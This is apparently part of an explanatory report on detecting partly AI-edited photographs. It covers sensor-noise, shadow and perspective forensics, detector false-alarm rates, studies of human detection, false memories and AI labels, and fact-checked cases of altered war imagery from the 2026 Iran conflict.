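Each pixel in a camera's sensor has a small, permanent error in its sensitivity, k. If k is 0.01, the pixel reads 1% too bright in every photograph. To estimate k for each pixel, an investigator takes many pictures with the same camera, subtracts a smoothed copy of each, and averages what is left. Averaging cancels out the random noise and leaves the fixed pattern of errors. The investigator then checks whether the same pattern appears in each region of the disputed photograph.

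Unlike a localiser's map, this can show which part of a picture the camera recorded. If the car matches the owner's phone and the road doesn't, the investigator knows that the phone recorded the car and that the road has a different origin.

The size of the region matters, as it did for the simple watermark. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between a genuine region and the camera's pattern is 0.03. Over N pixels, the expected score is then 0.03 × √N standard deviations, compared with 0 for a generated region:

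| Region | Pixels | Expected score if genuine | Error rate with the cut-off halfway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small dent | 2,500 | 1.5 | 23% |
| Large dent | 10,000 | 3 | 7% |
| Stretch of road | 250,000 | 15 | almost 0% |

Sensor-noise methods are thus better suited to detecting a replaced setting than a small added event. Nebioglu and colleagues conclude that classical sensor-noise methods fail when an edited picture keeps its original pixels outside the edit, because the pattern there is intact. This is convincing for small edits, but most of the junction picture would lack the pattern, so a regional test should have a large area in which to detect its absence. Their measurement covered the unedited areas, so it doesn't show how well such a test would perform.

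The night scene also makes the pattern hard to detect in dark areas, because the fixed error multiplies the light. A pixel with a k of 0.01 gains 2 grey levels on a pale door with a brightness of 200, but only 0.05 on a black road with a brightness of 5, which rounding would erase. A genuine photograph of a dark junction might have almost no pattern on the road either, so an investigator should compare only areas bright enough to carry one.

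If an editor redrew the whole picture, the pattern is missing from the car as well. The test can then establish that these are not the phone's original pixels, but a photograph from another phone, or one that a messaging app had heavily compressed, could give the same result.

Pasting the car onto a real photograph of a junction produces an image with two genuine patterns. These differ if the photographs came from different cameras. If the same phone took both, the test can still detect a car that the forger moved or resized, because the pattern is tied to fixed positions on the sensor and the car's part of it no longer lines up. The test would miss a car photographed with the same phone and pasted at its original size in exactly its original position.

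This comparison requires the camera or a good set of photographs from it. Modern phones complicate it because they merge several exposures and correct lens distortion, which can shift or weaken the pattern. A claims department that receives one small JPEG will seldom have enough material to make the comparison.

### Light, shadow and perspective

The other kind of evidence comes from the scene itself. Nebioglu and colleagues cite Hany Farid's 2009 survey for methods that check for inconsistent lighting and other signs of a composite. Geometric checks are attractive for heavily processed pictures because compression and screenshots change pixel values but do not move shadows or road markings within the scene.

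A light source, a point on an object and that point's shadow lie on one straight line. A camera without much lens distortion keeps straight lines straight, so if an investigator draws a line through each point and its shadow for several objects lit by the same source, the lines should all meet at one point in the picture or beyond its edge.

Suppose the sun was shining on the driveway and the car's wing mirror cast a sharp shadow on the door. If the forger keeps the car and generates a sunny junction around it, the line from the mirror to its shadow should pass through the point where the lines from the lamp posts to their shadows meet. If it clearly misses that point, the car and the posts were not lit by the same sun. The check is weaker at a junction by night, because each street lamp and headlight casts its own shadows. It is useless if the driveway photograph was taken on a cloudy day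 and has no sharp shadows.

Perspective supplies a check that works without shadows. On level ground, with the camera held roughly level, anything as high as the camera reaches exactly to the horizon. An object's height relative to the camera's is therefore:

height / camera height = (base − top) / (base − horizon)

Each term on the right is a row of pixels, counted down from the top of the picture. Suppose that the edges of the road meet at row 300, which gives the horizon. The genuine car's tyres are at row 700 and its roof is at row 400. The wreck, further away, has its tyres at row 500 and its roof at row 300:

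- Genuine car: (700 − 400) / (700 − 300) = 0.75
- Wreck: (500 − 300) / (500 − 300) = 1

If the two cars are the same model, they should be the same height, but the wreck comes out a third taller. If the first car is 1.5 metres tall, the wreck would be 2 metres tall, which is closer to the height of a van.

An investigator has to work out how large a measuring error would explain the mismatch. Here the heights would agree if the true horizon were at row 100. An investigator wouldn't misplace the horizon by 200 rows on a flat, straight road, but could if the road had a hill or a bend. Each line drawn from a shadow should likewise be a narrow wedge, to allow for uncertainty about where the shadow's edge falls. The shadows contradict each other only if the wedges have no area in common.

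Geometric analysis works best on a car pasted onto another real photograph, because the camera's height and the sun's position were fixed in both pictures before the forger combined them. A generator, however, can draw the junction to suit the car. None of the benchmarks described above measures how often current editors get shadows or perspective wrong, so a consistent scene should be treated as only weak evidence that a picture is genuine. The method has almost nothing to measure when the only fake element is a dent in a door, because the car, the ground and the main shadows are all real.

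### How many flagged pictures are really edited

Suppose that a platform runs a detector on 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 have replaced backgrounds or similar edits. It uses Mesorch after training on BG-REAL, which caught 87.9% of edited images and wrongly flagged 5.5% of untouched ones:

- Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.879 = 879
- False alarms: 99,000 × 0.055 = 5,445
- Share of flags that are correct: 879 / (879 + 5,445) = 13.9%

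About six in seven flagged photographs are therefore unedited, although the detector is among the best in the benchmark. The false alarms dominate because there are 99 times as many unedited photographs to make mistakes on. The result depends heavily on how common edits are:

| Edited photographs in 100,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
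| 1,000 | 879 | 5,445 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 8,790 | 4,950 | 64% |
| 50,000 | 43,950 | 2,750 | 94% |

The last row is close to the mix in a typical benchmark, which is one reason detectors look much better in published results than they would in daily use. A claims department that tests only files with other warning signs might be nearer the middle row, and one that tests every photograph customers send is probably nearer the first.

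The false-positive rate varied across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. In the first row, 19% of the flags would be correct at a rate of 3.7%, and 11% at a rate of 7.3%. The rate can be higher for subjects missing from the training data. Uluirmak and Kurban left animals out of the training, and Mesorch wrongly flagged 12.8% of unedited animal pictures, including controls. At that rate, only about 6% of the flags would be correct, even if the detector still caught 87.9% of the edits.

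A flag still raises the chance that a photograph is edited from 1% to 14%, which may justify a closer look but hardly an accusation. A flag from a second detector with the same error rates would raise it to 72% if the two detectors' mistakes were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. Two detectors that both respond to an autoencoder trace will tend to flag the same authentic photographs, and in the worst case the second adds nothing. A sensor-noise mismatch or an impossible shadow is better confirmation because it has different causes of error.

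## How viewers judge and remember partly generated photographs

Most people who see a partly edited photograph decide whether to believe it just by looking, often for a few seconds on a phone, without running a detector. They can misjudge a picture even when the scene is real, as some viewers did with one from Minneapolis.

In January 2026, immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. One frame of grainy video from the scene shows him falling to his knees among the officers with a phone in his hand, while one of them points a gun at his head. Somebody sharpened the frame with AI, and some social media users saw a weapon in place of the phone, according to an AFP report in Dawn. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, identified the tool as Google's Gemini. According to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced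 image of Minneapolis shooting shared online*, the forensics researcher Hany Farid told AFP that the picture was an enhanced version of a real video frame.

The original frame probably had too little detail to show what the object was, so the model generated something plausible. Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, reportedly said that Pretti had been "brandishing" a gun, which local authorities denied. Viewers who had heard her account may have expected to see a gun. Lead Stories (2026) published an animation that switches between the original frame and the enhanced one. It also found that commenters had drawn various conclusions from the picture.

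Those comments show that some people made the mistake, but not how many, or whether the picture changed anyone's mind. Researchers have tested whether people notice partial edits, whether the edits distort memory, and how labels affect trust. No experiment seems to have tested replaced settings on their own.

### Spotting a replaced object

In *SAGI*, Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice edited objects in real photographs. They gave a language model a caption and a list of the objects in each photograph, and it selected one object and generated a prompt for its replacement. An inpainting model then made the edit. The edits added a golden retriever to one photograph and, to another, a white rabbit sitting inside a laptop.

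The researchers kept roughly the better half of their test edits, as scored by an automatic measure of image quality. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to sort these:

1. GPT-4o judged whether the edited picture looked realistic by itself.
2. If it did, GPT-4o compared the picture with the original and chose the more realistic of the two. It did this twice, with the order reversed the second time.
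3. The edit counted as deceptive if GPT-4o chose it at least once, or rated the two pictures as equal both times.

The retriever passed and the rabbit didn't. The researchers reversed the order because a confident judge should give the same answer either way.

Forty-two people then judged 1,000 pictures: 500 genuine photographs, 250 edits that had passed and 250 that had failed. No photograph appeared in both its original and its edited form. Each picture received three to five judgements, and participants also marked where they thought the edit was. The last column gives the overlap between the marked and edited areas, where 1 is a perfect match.

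| Edited pictures | Share that people recognised as edited | Overlap with the true edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed GPT-4o's test | 73.7% | 0.399 |
| Before sorting | 54.9% | 0.264 |
| Passed GPT-4o's test | 35.2% | 0.127 |

In their abstract, Giakoumoglou and colleagues say that viewers' accuracy fell from 74% to 35% after they applied their method, which selects the more convincing edits without changing them. Those figures compare the edits that failed the selection with the edits that passed. Accuracy was about 20 points lower for the edits that passed than for the unsorted edits.

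Ordinary measures of quality and beauty were much less useful for identifying the convincing edits. An attractive picture can still contain something implausible, such as a rabbit in a laptop. When the researchers split the same pictures by their quality or beauty scores, people's accuracy on the two halves differed by at most 12.9 points, compared with 38.5 when GPT-4o sorted them.

An accuracy of 35% looks worse than tossing a coin, but it covers only the edited pictures. It means that people caught 35% of the convincing edits and took the other 65% for genuine photographs. Somebody who called every picture genuine would score 0% on this measure and 100% on the genuine photographs. Whether people did worse than guessing therefore depends on how often they also called genuine photographs edited:

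| Genuine photographs wrongly called edited | Accuracy on an equal mix of genuine photographs and convincing edits |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 62.6% |
| 28.4% | 53.4% |
| 35.2% | 50% |
| 50% | 42.6% |

The second row uses the false-alarm rate from a study by Nebioglu and colleagues, whose 153 participants detected 63.8% of ordinary inpainted pictures and 56.2% of those with the original pixels restored outside the edit. With that false-alarm rate, people would be slightly better than chance on the convincing edits. The pictures and participants were different, so this is only a rough guide.

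People do not seem to be much better at identifying wholly generated images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to tell photographs from deliberately difficult Midjourney images, and their average accuracy was 54%.

The participants in these tests knew they were looking for fakes, which people scrolling through a feed usually aren't. The enhanced Pretti picture had an obvious fault, an officer with no head, yet it spread widely enough to appear on the floor of the US Senate, according to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026). The edits in *SAGI* changed objects inside real scenes, so they are closer to added events than to replaced settings. A replaced setting gives viewers a larger generated region where they might find a mistake, though they may spend most of their time looking at the car.

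### Remembering the original

A neighbour who saw the car in its driveway that evening might later see the junction picture and misremember where the car was. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested whether an edited picture can distort people's memory of the original.

The 200 participants, all living in the United States, looked through 24 unedited photographs for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Next, they were split into four groups of 50, and each group saw a different second set of pictures. Finally, they answered a question about each original, such as whether the bride had been smiling, with "unsure" as an option, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A wrong answer counted as a false memory.

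The researchers had used Photoshop's AI tools to edit 12 of the 24 photographs. The results for those 12 were:

| Second set of pictures | False memories | Average confidence in them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same photographs again | 18.9% | 4.5 |
| AI videos made from the originals | 23.7% | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 5.0 |
| AI videos made from the edited photographs | 38.7% | 5.4 |

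The edited photographs produced 3.8 false memories out of 12, compared with 2.3 for the originals. The groups did not differ significantly on 12 other photographs that nobody had edited, which is good evidence that the edits caused the additional false memories.

The evidence on confidence is weaker, because confidence in false memories was significantly higher than in the control group only among people who saw videos made from edited photographs. The smaller rise for edited stills could be due to chance. Yildirim (2026), in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, wrote that people who saw the altered images were overly confident in their false recollections, which fits the results for videos better than those for stills.

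Yildirim was one of several journalists who covered the research in October 2026, after Pattie Maes, one of the researchers, spoke to the *Washington Post*. The coverage probably described the 2024 experiment, because Montoro's *Un experimento del MIT demuestra cómo la IA puede manipular lo que recordamos* (2026) gives the same numbers of photographs and participants as the 2024 paper.

The edits most like a replaced setting were those to the environment, such as a different background or time of day. In the edited-photograph group, false memories of these details rose from 9.5% to 24.8%, the largest relative increase among the three types of edit. The rate rose from 19.0% to 41.8% for edits to people and from 15.6% to 20.9% for edits to objects. This comparison was exploratory, with only 12 pictures divided among the three types, and changing the time of day is a much smaller edit than inventing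 a road junction.

A participant who answered wrongly might have forgotten the bride's expression and answered from the picture they saw last, without forming a vivid false memory. That would still be a serious error in a witness statement, but it might be easier to correct than a false memory. The participants took the test shortly after seeing the second set, so the result doesn't show whether the errors would last for weeks.

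Neither scepticism of the media nor familiarity with AI filters clearly protected participants. Older participants made slightly fewer errors, about 0.3 fewer per decade of age.

Text can distort memory too. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes a study in which misleading AI summaries of a video cut eyewitness accuracy from 84% to 45%. Participants in both experiments had first seen what really happened, as had anyone who watched the video of Pretti's shooting before seeing the enhanced frame. A claims handler who has never seen the driveway has no memory of it to distort, so the risk is simply that the handler will believe the photograph.

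### What labels do to trust

Participants in the memory experiment made these errors even though the second set was labelled "AI-enhanced image". The researchers conclude that such labels may not be enough. But every group, including the control group, saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether the label reduced errors.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, compared people who saw AI labels with people who didn't. They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 participants in the EU and the United States and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and each half had equal numbers of true and false claims. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third group saw labels that were wrong on one in three posts.

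Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims illustrated by AI images when the images were labelled, and 82.1% when they weren't. But participants in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated by AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated by human-made images. They seem to have taken a label to mean that the claim was false, and the lack of one to mean that it was true.

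Labelling some images can therefore make people more likely to believe a false claim shown with an unlabelled image. The effect was small, but it made people slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, on a scale where 0 is guessing. A junction picture that had lost its label might seem more credible as a result, while a harmless edit like Ro Khanna's blurred family photos could seem less credible if it kept its label.

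The experiment tested only the label "AI-Generated", so it doesn't show whether people would read "AI-edited" differently. The researchers also held focus groups with 18 people, some of whom suggested separate labels such as "edited with AI". One worried that this would make the system too complicated. Participants disagreed about minor edits such as background enhancements, which a few thought needed no label.

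Some evidence suggests that a label's wording matters. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Epstein and colleagues in which people connected both "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Manipulated" on its own to mean that somebody intended to mislead. They also cite a study of news headlines by Altay and Gilardi, whose participants distrusted labelled headlines because they assumed that AI had written the whole text. People may make the same assumption about a partly generated photograph with a general AI label. To test this, researchers would need to show people the same partial edit under both labels, which neither the memory experiment nor the label experiment did.

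A more detailed disclosure could mark the generated region. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) built a trial social media feed that does this and tested it on 15 viewers with posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. On a scale of 1 to 5, viewers rated the credibility of a wholly generated example at 1.53 on average, a partly generated one at 2.33 and an unedited one at 4.27. However, the three examples showed different things and had different disclosures, so the partial edit may not explain why the partly generated picture scored lower than the unedited one. Viewers gave another declared edit, a picture of graves, an average of 3.47 for how far they trusted its authenticity.

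Several viewers said that the disclosures drew their attention to small changes. One had not realised that AI could alter details in a real image, and another trusted the picture of the graves less because the editing seemed unnecessary. In 26 of 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image, which is reasonable when a label accurately says that a scene is fabricated.

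The accuracy of a marked region depends on the person who marks it. LeeYouk also asked 15 creators to upload three pictures each and disclose any use of AI in them. For the edited picture of the graves, four creators marked almost the whole image, four marked part of it and seven marked nothing. Three creators marked only part of a picture that was entirely AI-generated.

### Intentions and actions

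LeeYouk's viewers also rated how likely they were to share each example. The averages were 1.33 for the wholly generated picture, 1.73 for the partly generated one and 3.40 for the unedited one. These ratings are predictions of their own behaviour, which people often get wrong.

The same problem affects claims about elections. Yildirim mentions a 2025 study in which deepfakes and AI-written text gave people false memories of invented political scandals and reduced their intention to vote. But it is easier to change a stated intention than a vote. The participants also did not see partly edited real photographs.

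None of these experiments measured whether an edited photograph led an insurer to pay a claim. A claims handler who misses a generated dent may still refuse to pay because the repair invoice doesn't match the damage. Another may suspect the dent is fake but pay anyway because investigating would cost more than the repair.

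## War imagery built on real places and people

Most people who see a satellite picture of a bombed military base do not know what the base looked like before and cannot visit it, which makes it easier to fake an event at a real place. The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran struck back across the Gulf, produced several well-documented examples. In some, people added destruction to old pictures, while in others they used AI to sharpen or exaggerate genuine pictures of real events.

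### A radar in the wrong country

Early in the war, the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite pictures on X. They supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike.

The "before" picture is genuine, but it does not show Qatar. According to DW's *Fact check* (2026), it matches a Google Earth capture of a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025. The "after" picture is an AI-altered version of the same capture, with generated debris and damage. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) points out extra buildings at the top and bottom of the frame, absent from the "before" picture. An edit confined to the radar would not have added them, so the model probably redrew the whole scene. Google's detector found SynthID in the "after" picture, which established only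 that Google's AI had made all or part of it.

The newspaper offered the pair of images as proof that Iran had "completely destroyed" the radar. A row of parked cars helped expose the manipulation. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the cars are in identical positions in the authentic image and the manipulated one. If a satellite had photographed the base after a strike in 2026, at least some of the cars would have moved since February 2025.

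The strength of this clue depends on how much the cars normally move. If the row had 20 spaces, each as likely to be full as empty, two unrelated photographs would show the same pattern about once in a million pairs (1 in 2²⁰). Real car parks are less random, because people have favourite spaces and some vehicles stand idle for months. If each space had a 90% chance of looking the same in both photographs, the whole row would match 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and the clue would be fairly weak. But cars are unlikely to move so little over a whole year at a working base that had just come under attack.

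Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain, which complicates the verdict. *The New York Times* published satellite pictures from Planet Labs and Airbus that show real damage there, and Reuters published pictures of damage to a white dome that also appears in the *Tehran Times* pair. The real damage differs in detail from the generated damage. According to Al Jazeera, two Iranian missiles also hit Al Udeid, the American base in Qatar that other people sharing the pair had named.

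The picture is therefore fake, but a reader told this could easily conclude that the base was unharmed. A reader who hears about the real damage could make the opposite mistake and decide that the picture was more or less accurate. It got the country and the appearance of the damage wrong, and it would have been just as false if Iran had missed the base.

The newspaper's post had more than 950,000 views by late March, according to DW. Chopra's figure of "millions" is consistent with this because it covers the picture's spread across platforms and languages. Neither figure shows how many people believed the picture, since views include repeat visits, people who scrolled past and people who came from a fact check. Nobody seems to have asked viewers what they concluded from it.

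### Smoke over real oil tanks

Iranian missiles also targeted Qatar's liquefied natural gas facilities, and false pictures of the results followed. One was a black-and-white satellite view of the Ras Laffan refinery with smoke plumes. The tanks are real, and DW found the same layout on Google Earth, but somebody had added the plumes. An X account posted the picture as evidence of burning oil fields. It appeared many times online, though DW gives no count of views.

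The plumes looked too alike, and all the explosions were at nearly the same stage, which is unlikely if missiles hit different tanks at different moments. DW concluded that somebody had cloned the explosions.

Cloning parts of an image doesn't require AI. In 2006 the photographer Adnan Hajj thickened the smoke in a photograph of Beirut by copying parts of it, and Reuters withdrew all 920 of his photographs, according to Kaptur's *A Question of Trust*. Brady Africk, an open-source intelligence researcher, told Chopra that some manipulated satellite pictures now in circulation also look handmade, with damage added to images that showed none. Ras Laffan is a clear case of a false event in a real place, but there is little evidence that a model generated the smoke.

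The account that posted the picture also posed as MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite imagery, and used its logos. This was plausible because the real MizarVision had published pictures of American military activity during the war. But the company posts only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and had warned in February that any X account using its name was an impostor. The false account, now offline, dated from January and gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland".

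A second picture of burning Qatari oil fields was in colour and had the visible mark of Google's Gemini in one corner. DW thinks it probably began as a real satellite image, because a reverse image search turned up several recent reposts. The reposts are weak evidence, since they show only that the picture spread. Without a matching satellite image like the one of Ras Laffan, the whole landscape could have been generated.

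### A sharpened pilot and an enlarged fire

Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15s by mistake on 1 March, and all six crew members ejected safely, according to US Central Command. A crisp photograph of a pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man then spread on X, Facebook, Instagram, Threads and Reddit, and some news outlets published it. One X account wrote that the man had confronted the pilot with a metal pipe after mistaking him for an Iranian.

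A photograph from the Middle East war shows a pilot with only four fingers on each hand. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) reports that AFP's fact-checkers found Google's SynthID watermark in it, but also found an earlier version on Telegram that was identical but blurry. A video of the same scene had begun circulating on 2 March, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. AFP concluded that the encounter appeared genuine. Somebody had probably asked Google's AI to sharpen the blurry picture, and the model had invented the fine detail, including much of the pilot's face.

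Snopes, an American fact-checking site, reached a harsher verdict. In *Fake image of man in Kuwait confronting crashed US fighter pilot*, Christensen explains that Snopes treats AI-enhanced images as fake even if they are based on authentic ones. Snopes also had less evidence, because it could not verify the blurry picture or the video and was waiting for a reply from the US military.

The Snopes rule is sensible for anyone who wants to identify the pilot, since the face in the sharp picture is partly a guess. AFP's evidence is more helpful for establishing whether the encounter happened. Even a sharp photograph of the two men can't confirm the story of mistaken identity, because it can't show what one of them was thinking.

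After Iranian strikes targeted the area around Erbil airport in Iraq on 1 March, social media users shared a picture that exaggerated the size of a fire nearby. AFP's fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in it, then found the original, which shows the same scene with a far smaller fire, a smaller column of smoke and duller colours. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) also reproduces a picture of smoke near the airport that an AFP photographer took that day, which is independent evidence that something burned. It is unclear how many people saw the exaggerated version.

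The caption "fire near Erbil airport" would have been true of both versions, but the enlarged one deceives people about how much damage Iran did, which was probably what most of them wanted to know. Whoever made it may not have intended to deceive. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick quote experts who warn that enhancing an image can accidentally generate new content, as happened when software sharpened the frame of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis.

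### A Baghdad kitchen presented as Balochistan

On 22 February 2026, an X user posted a picture of a soldier in a kitchen pointing his gun at a group of women and children. The caption identified them as Baloch women and Pakistani soldiers. Balochistan is a Pakistani province with a long-running separatist conflict.

The people and the kitchen were both in the original photograph, although the picture looks at first as if real people had been moved into a setting in another country. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani organisation, traced the picture to one that Darko Bandic took for the Associated Press in eastern Baghdad on 3 October 2006. Bandic's photograph shows an American soldier searching a house while women and children look on.

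Soch Fact Check lists three differences between the pictures: the soldier's posture, the women's clothes and the overall colours. The posture matters most because it turns a search into a threat. The different clothes might help the women pass as Baloch, though Soch Fact Check doesn't say how they differ. The caption was mainly responsible for moving the scene to Balochistan and changing the soldier's nationality. In the terms used for the car at the junction, somebody altered an event inside a real scene and then added a false caption about the place and date.

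The reflection of the women and children in the oven first raised suspicion because it didn't quite match the people in the room. Google's tools indicated that the company's AI had created or edited the picture. A reverse image search found only other copies of the altered version, but several commenters under the post recognised the photograph as one from Iraq. Soch Fact Check then found the original on news sites and in the Associated Press archive, along with other pictures from the same room.

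Those other pictures are useful evidence because a series from one room, held in a news agency's archive, is much harder to dismiss as staged or altered than a single old photograph. Soch Fact Check says only that the viral image is "likely" to come from Bandic's photograph, which is a little cautious given how closely the scenes match.

The picture appeared on X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The news outlet Afghanistan International had also used it in an article dated 3 February, nearly three weeks before the X post. The article was about UNICEF condemning the killing of children during attacks in Balochistan, so a picture from a different war illustrated a report of real violence.

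### Real people without a real photograph

It is hard to find a clear wartime case in which a forger kept a photographed person intact and invented the surroundings. Several candidates fail because nobody has found a source photograph of the person. After Iranian state media announced that Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had died in an airstrike, a picture circulated of him lying under rubble. Google's detector found a watermark in it, but Summers identifies no source photograph. The model may have generated his likeness because his face appeared often in its training data, in which case the picture preserves no part of a real photograph.

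The closest match to a real subject in a fabricated setting is a 72-second video posted by Benjamin Netanyahu's official account. In it, the Israeli prime minister seemed to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the Spanish broadcaster's fact-checkers found the picture was real and the voice AI-generated, so his speech was fabricated but his setting was not.

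Forgers of war imagery may have little need to put a real person into a fabricated setting. A false caption can place someone in another country without any editing, as it did with the family in Baghdad, and most viewers can't tell one damaged street from another. Alternatively, such pictures may exist, but checkers may not have found the source photographs.

### How SalamPix pictures reached newsrooms

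Many editors would distrust the source of the *Tehran Times* picture, but the pictures from SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency, reached editors through agencies they already trusted. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) describe the route in *Fact check*. SalamPix sent the pictures to Abaca Press in France, which passed them to the German agencies dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago and to ANP, the largest news agency in the Netherlands. From there they went to *Der Spiegel*, the Dutch broadcaster RTL and many others, including DW itself.

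An Iranian photographer later admitted to having put pictures from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards into the agency's system without labelling them. That detail comes from The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, which also gives the results of tests that the forensics company Neuramancer ran for *Der Spiegel*. DW examined further pictures by eye:

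| SalamPix picture | Examined by | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iranian aircraft carrier from the air | Neuramancer | Likely AI-generated |
| Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba | Neuramancer | Likely AI-generated |
| Embassy building in Niger | Neuramancer | Likely AI-generated |
| Explosion in Tehran | Neuramancer | Traces of the AI tool Flux 2 |
| Iranian schoolgirls | Neuramancer | Clean |
| Tehran street after a missile strike | DW | AI-generated: nonsense lettering, bulging walls, impossible vehicles |
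| Gunman at a protest in January 2026 | DW | AI-generated: mismatched feet, a damaged hand, a shadow that doesn't fit |
| Protest in Mahabad, November 2022 | DW | Deformed hands, misaligned windows, a distorted face |

The street scene is the picture most likely to be wholly generated, because it has faults in the lettering, the buildings and the traffic. The explosion is harder to classify because Flux models can edit photographs as well as generate pictures, so traces of one don't show whether the picture began as a photograph of a real Tehran street. The explosion and the street scene may even be the same picture. Baig and Kietzmann write that humans had altered some of the SalamPix pictures by other means, but they call every example they analyse AI-generated. The case therefore contains no confirmed partial edit with a known original, though it does show how false pictures pass through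 agencies.

The agencies failed because they check suppliers more carefully than pictures. ANP receives about 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, according to Kaptur, and DW receives an average of 140,000. Spending thirty seconds on each of DW's images would take about 1,170 hours a day, or 146 people working eight-hour shifts. German case law generally allows a publisher to rely on material from a recognised agency until the publisher has a concrete reason for doubt, a principle called agency privilege.

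A tip from the Belgian agency Belga raised that doubt. ANP checked the metadata and the pixels, found several signs that pictures were not authentic, and blocked everything from SalamPix, about 1,000 photographs. Because the block covered the whole supplier, that total is not a count of fakes, and the one clean result in Neuramancer's small test suggests that some of the photographs were genuine.

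Kaptur cites a 2026 survey by Lars Bauernschmitt of 534 people in the picture industry, in which 23.6% of media outlets said they had published AI-generated content by accident, up from 18.6% a year earlier. The true share is probably higher, because outlets can report only the mistakes they have discovered.

Authentic photographs can also come under suspicion. On 1 March the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike in Niloofar Square in Tehran, for an outlet affiliated with the Iranian state. The photographs were authentic, but people circulated "heatmaps" that seemed to mark them as manipulated, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI content detection is being weaponized in the Iran war*. Abaca had distributed these pictures too, so an editor who had decided to distrust all Iranian pictures from that agency would have rejected authentic ones.

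### Finding the original

In the Bahrain, Erbil and Balochistan cases, fact-checkers found the original pictures, which proved that forgers had altered them. An original also shows what was changed, which a watermark does not. Only the original of the Erbil picture shows that there was a fire and that it was small.

A supposed original also needs checking, because anyone can blur a generated picture and post the result as its source. The blurry photograph of the pilot in Kuwait could in principle have been made from the sharp one in this way. AFP had three reasons to think otherwise. The blurry version had appeared earlier, detection tools classified it as real, and a video showed the same scene at a place that satellite imagery confirmed. The video is the strongest evidence, since a forger would have had to fake it too, and the detection results are the weakest.

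Matching the positions of parked cars in a satellite image, or of people in a kitchen, can prove that two pictures share a source, even if the altered pixels don't look wrong. Cars and people should have moved between one photograph and another. Buildings identify the location but are less useful for identifying the source photograph, because they would be in the same place in any genuine photograph of the site.

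Even so, published cases are a skewed sample. Fact-checkers mostly take up claims that have already gone viral, as Tuquero notes in a PolitiFact guide to war imagery. They can also identify a partial edit most confidently when its source is public, such as a Google Earth capture or a famous news photograph. If a forger starts from an unpublished picture, fact-checkers have no original to find. The cases above therefore can't show how common partial edits are in war, or what share of them are caught.

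### When new satellite pictures stop arriving

Independent satellite pictures can show what actually happened at a place, which the original photograph can't. When militants attacked the airport at Niamey, in Niger, pictures circulated of the main civilian terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor checked its own images and found that the pictures were false, its spokesperson Tomi Maxted told Chopra. Journalists also used satellite images in the first days of the Iran war. On 2 March, before the Pentagon had given details of the strike, CNN published an image of a still-smoking operations centre in Kuwait where a drone had killed six American service members.

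Much of that imagery came from Planet Labs, whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Its supply then shrank. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) gives the dates up to April:

| Date in 2026 | Planet's imagery of the region |
| --- | --- |
| 6 March | Four-day delay over the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 11 March | Delay extended to fourteen days, with all of Iran added |
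| 4 April | Indefinite hold on images taken since 8 March, with exceptions case by case |
| Early July | Planet restores its Middle East imagery, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) |
| Late November | Planet limits distribution at the US government's request, including over Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) |

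Planet said the first delays were a precaution to keep adversaries from using its pictures to target allied personnel and civilians. The April hold followed a request from the US government to all satellite imagery providers. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay already solved the targeting problem and that he doubted an indefinite hold added much. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from American companies, although that would be hard to detect from outside.

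Summers published a check of the *Tehran Times* forgery on 3 March, three days before the first delay, so the limits did not cause the forgery. Had they already applied, they would have weakened that check. With archived captures, a checker can still match the parked cars and show that somebody altered the picture, but can't tell whether the radar is standing without a new capture. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the blackout removed independent verification in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing over what happened.

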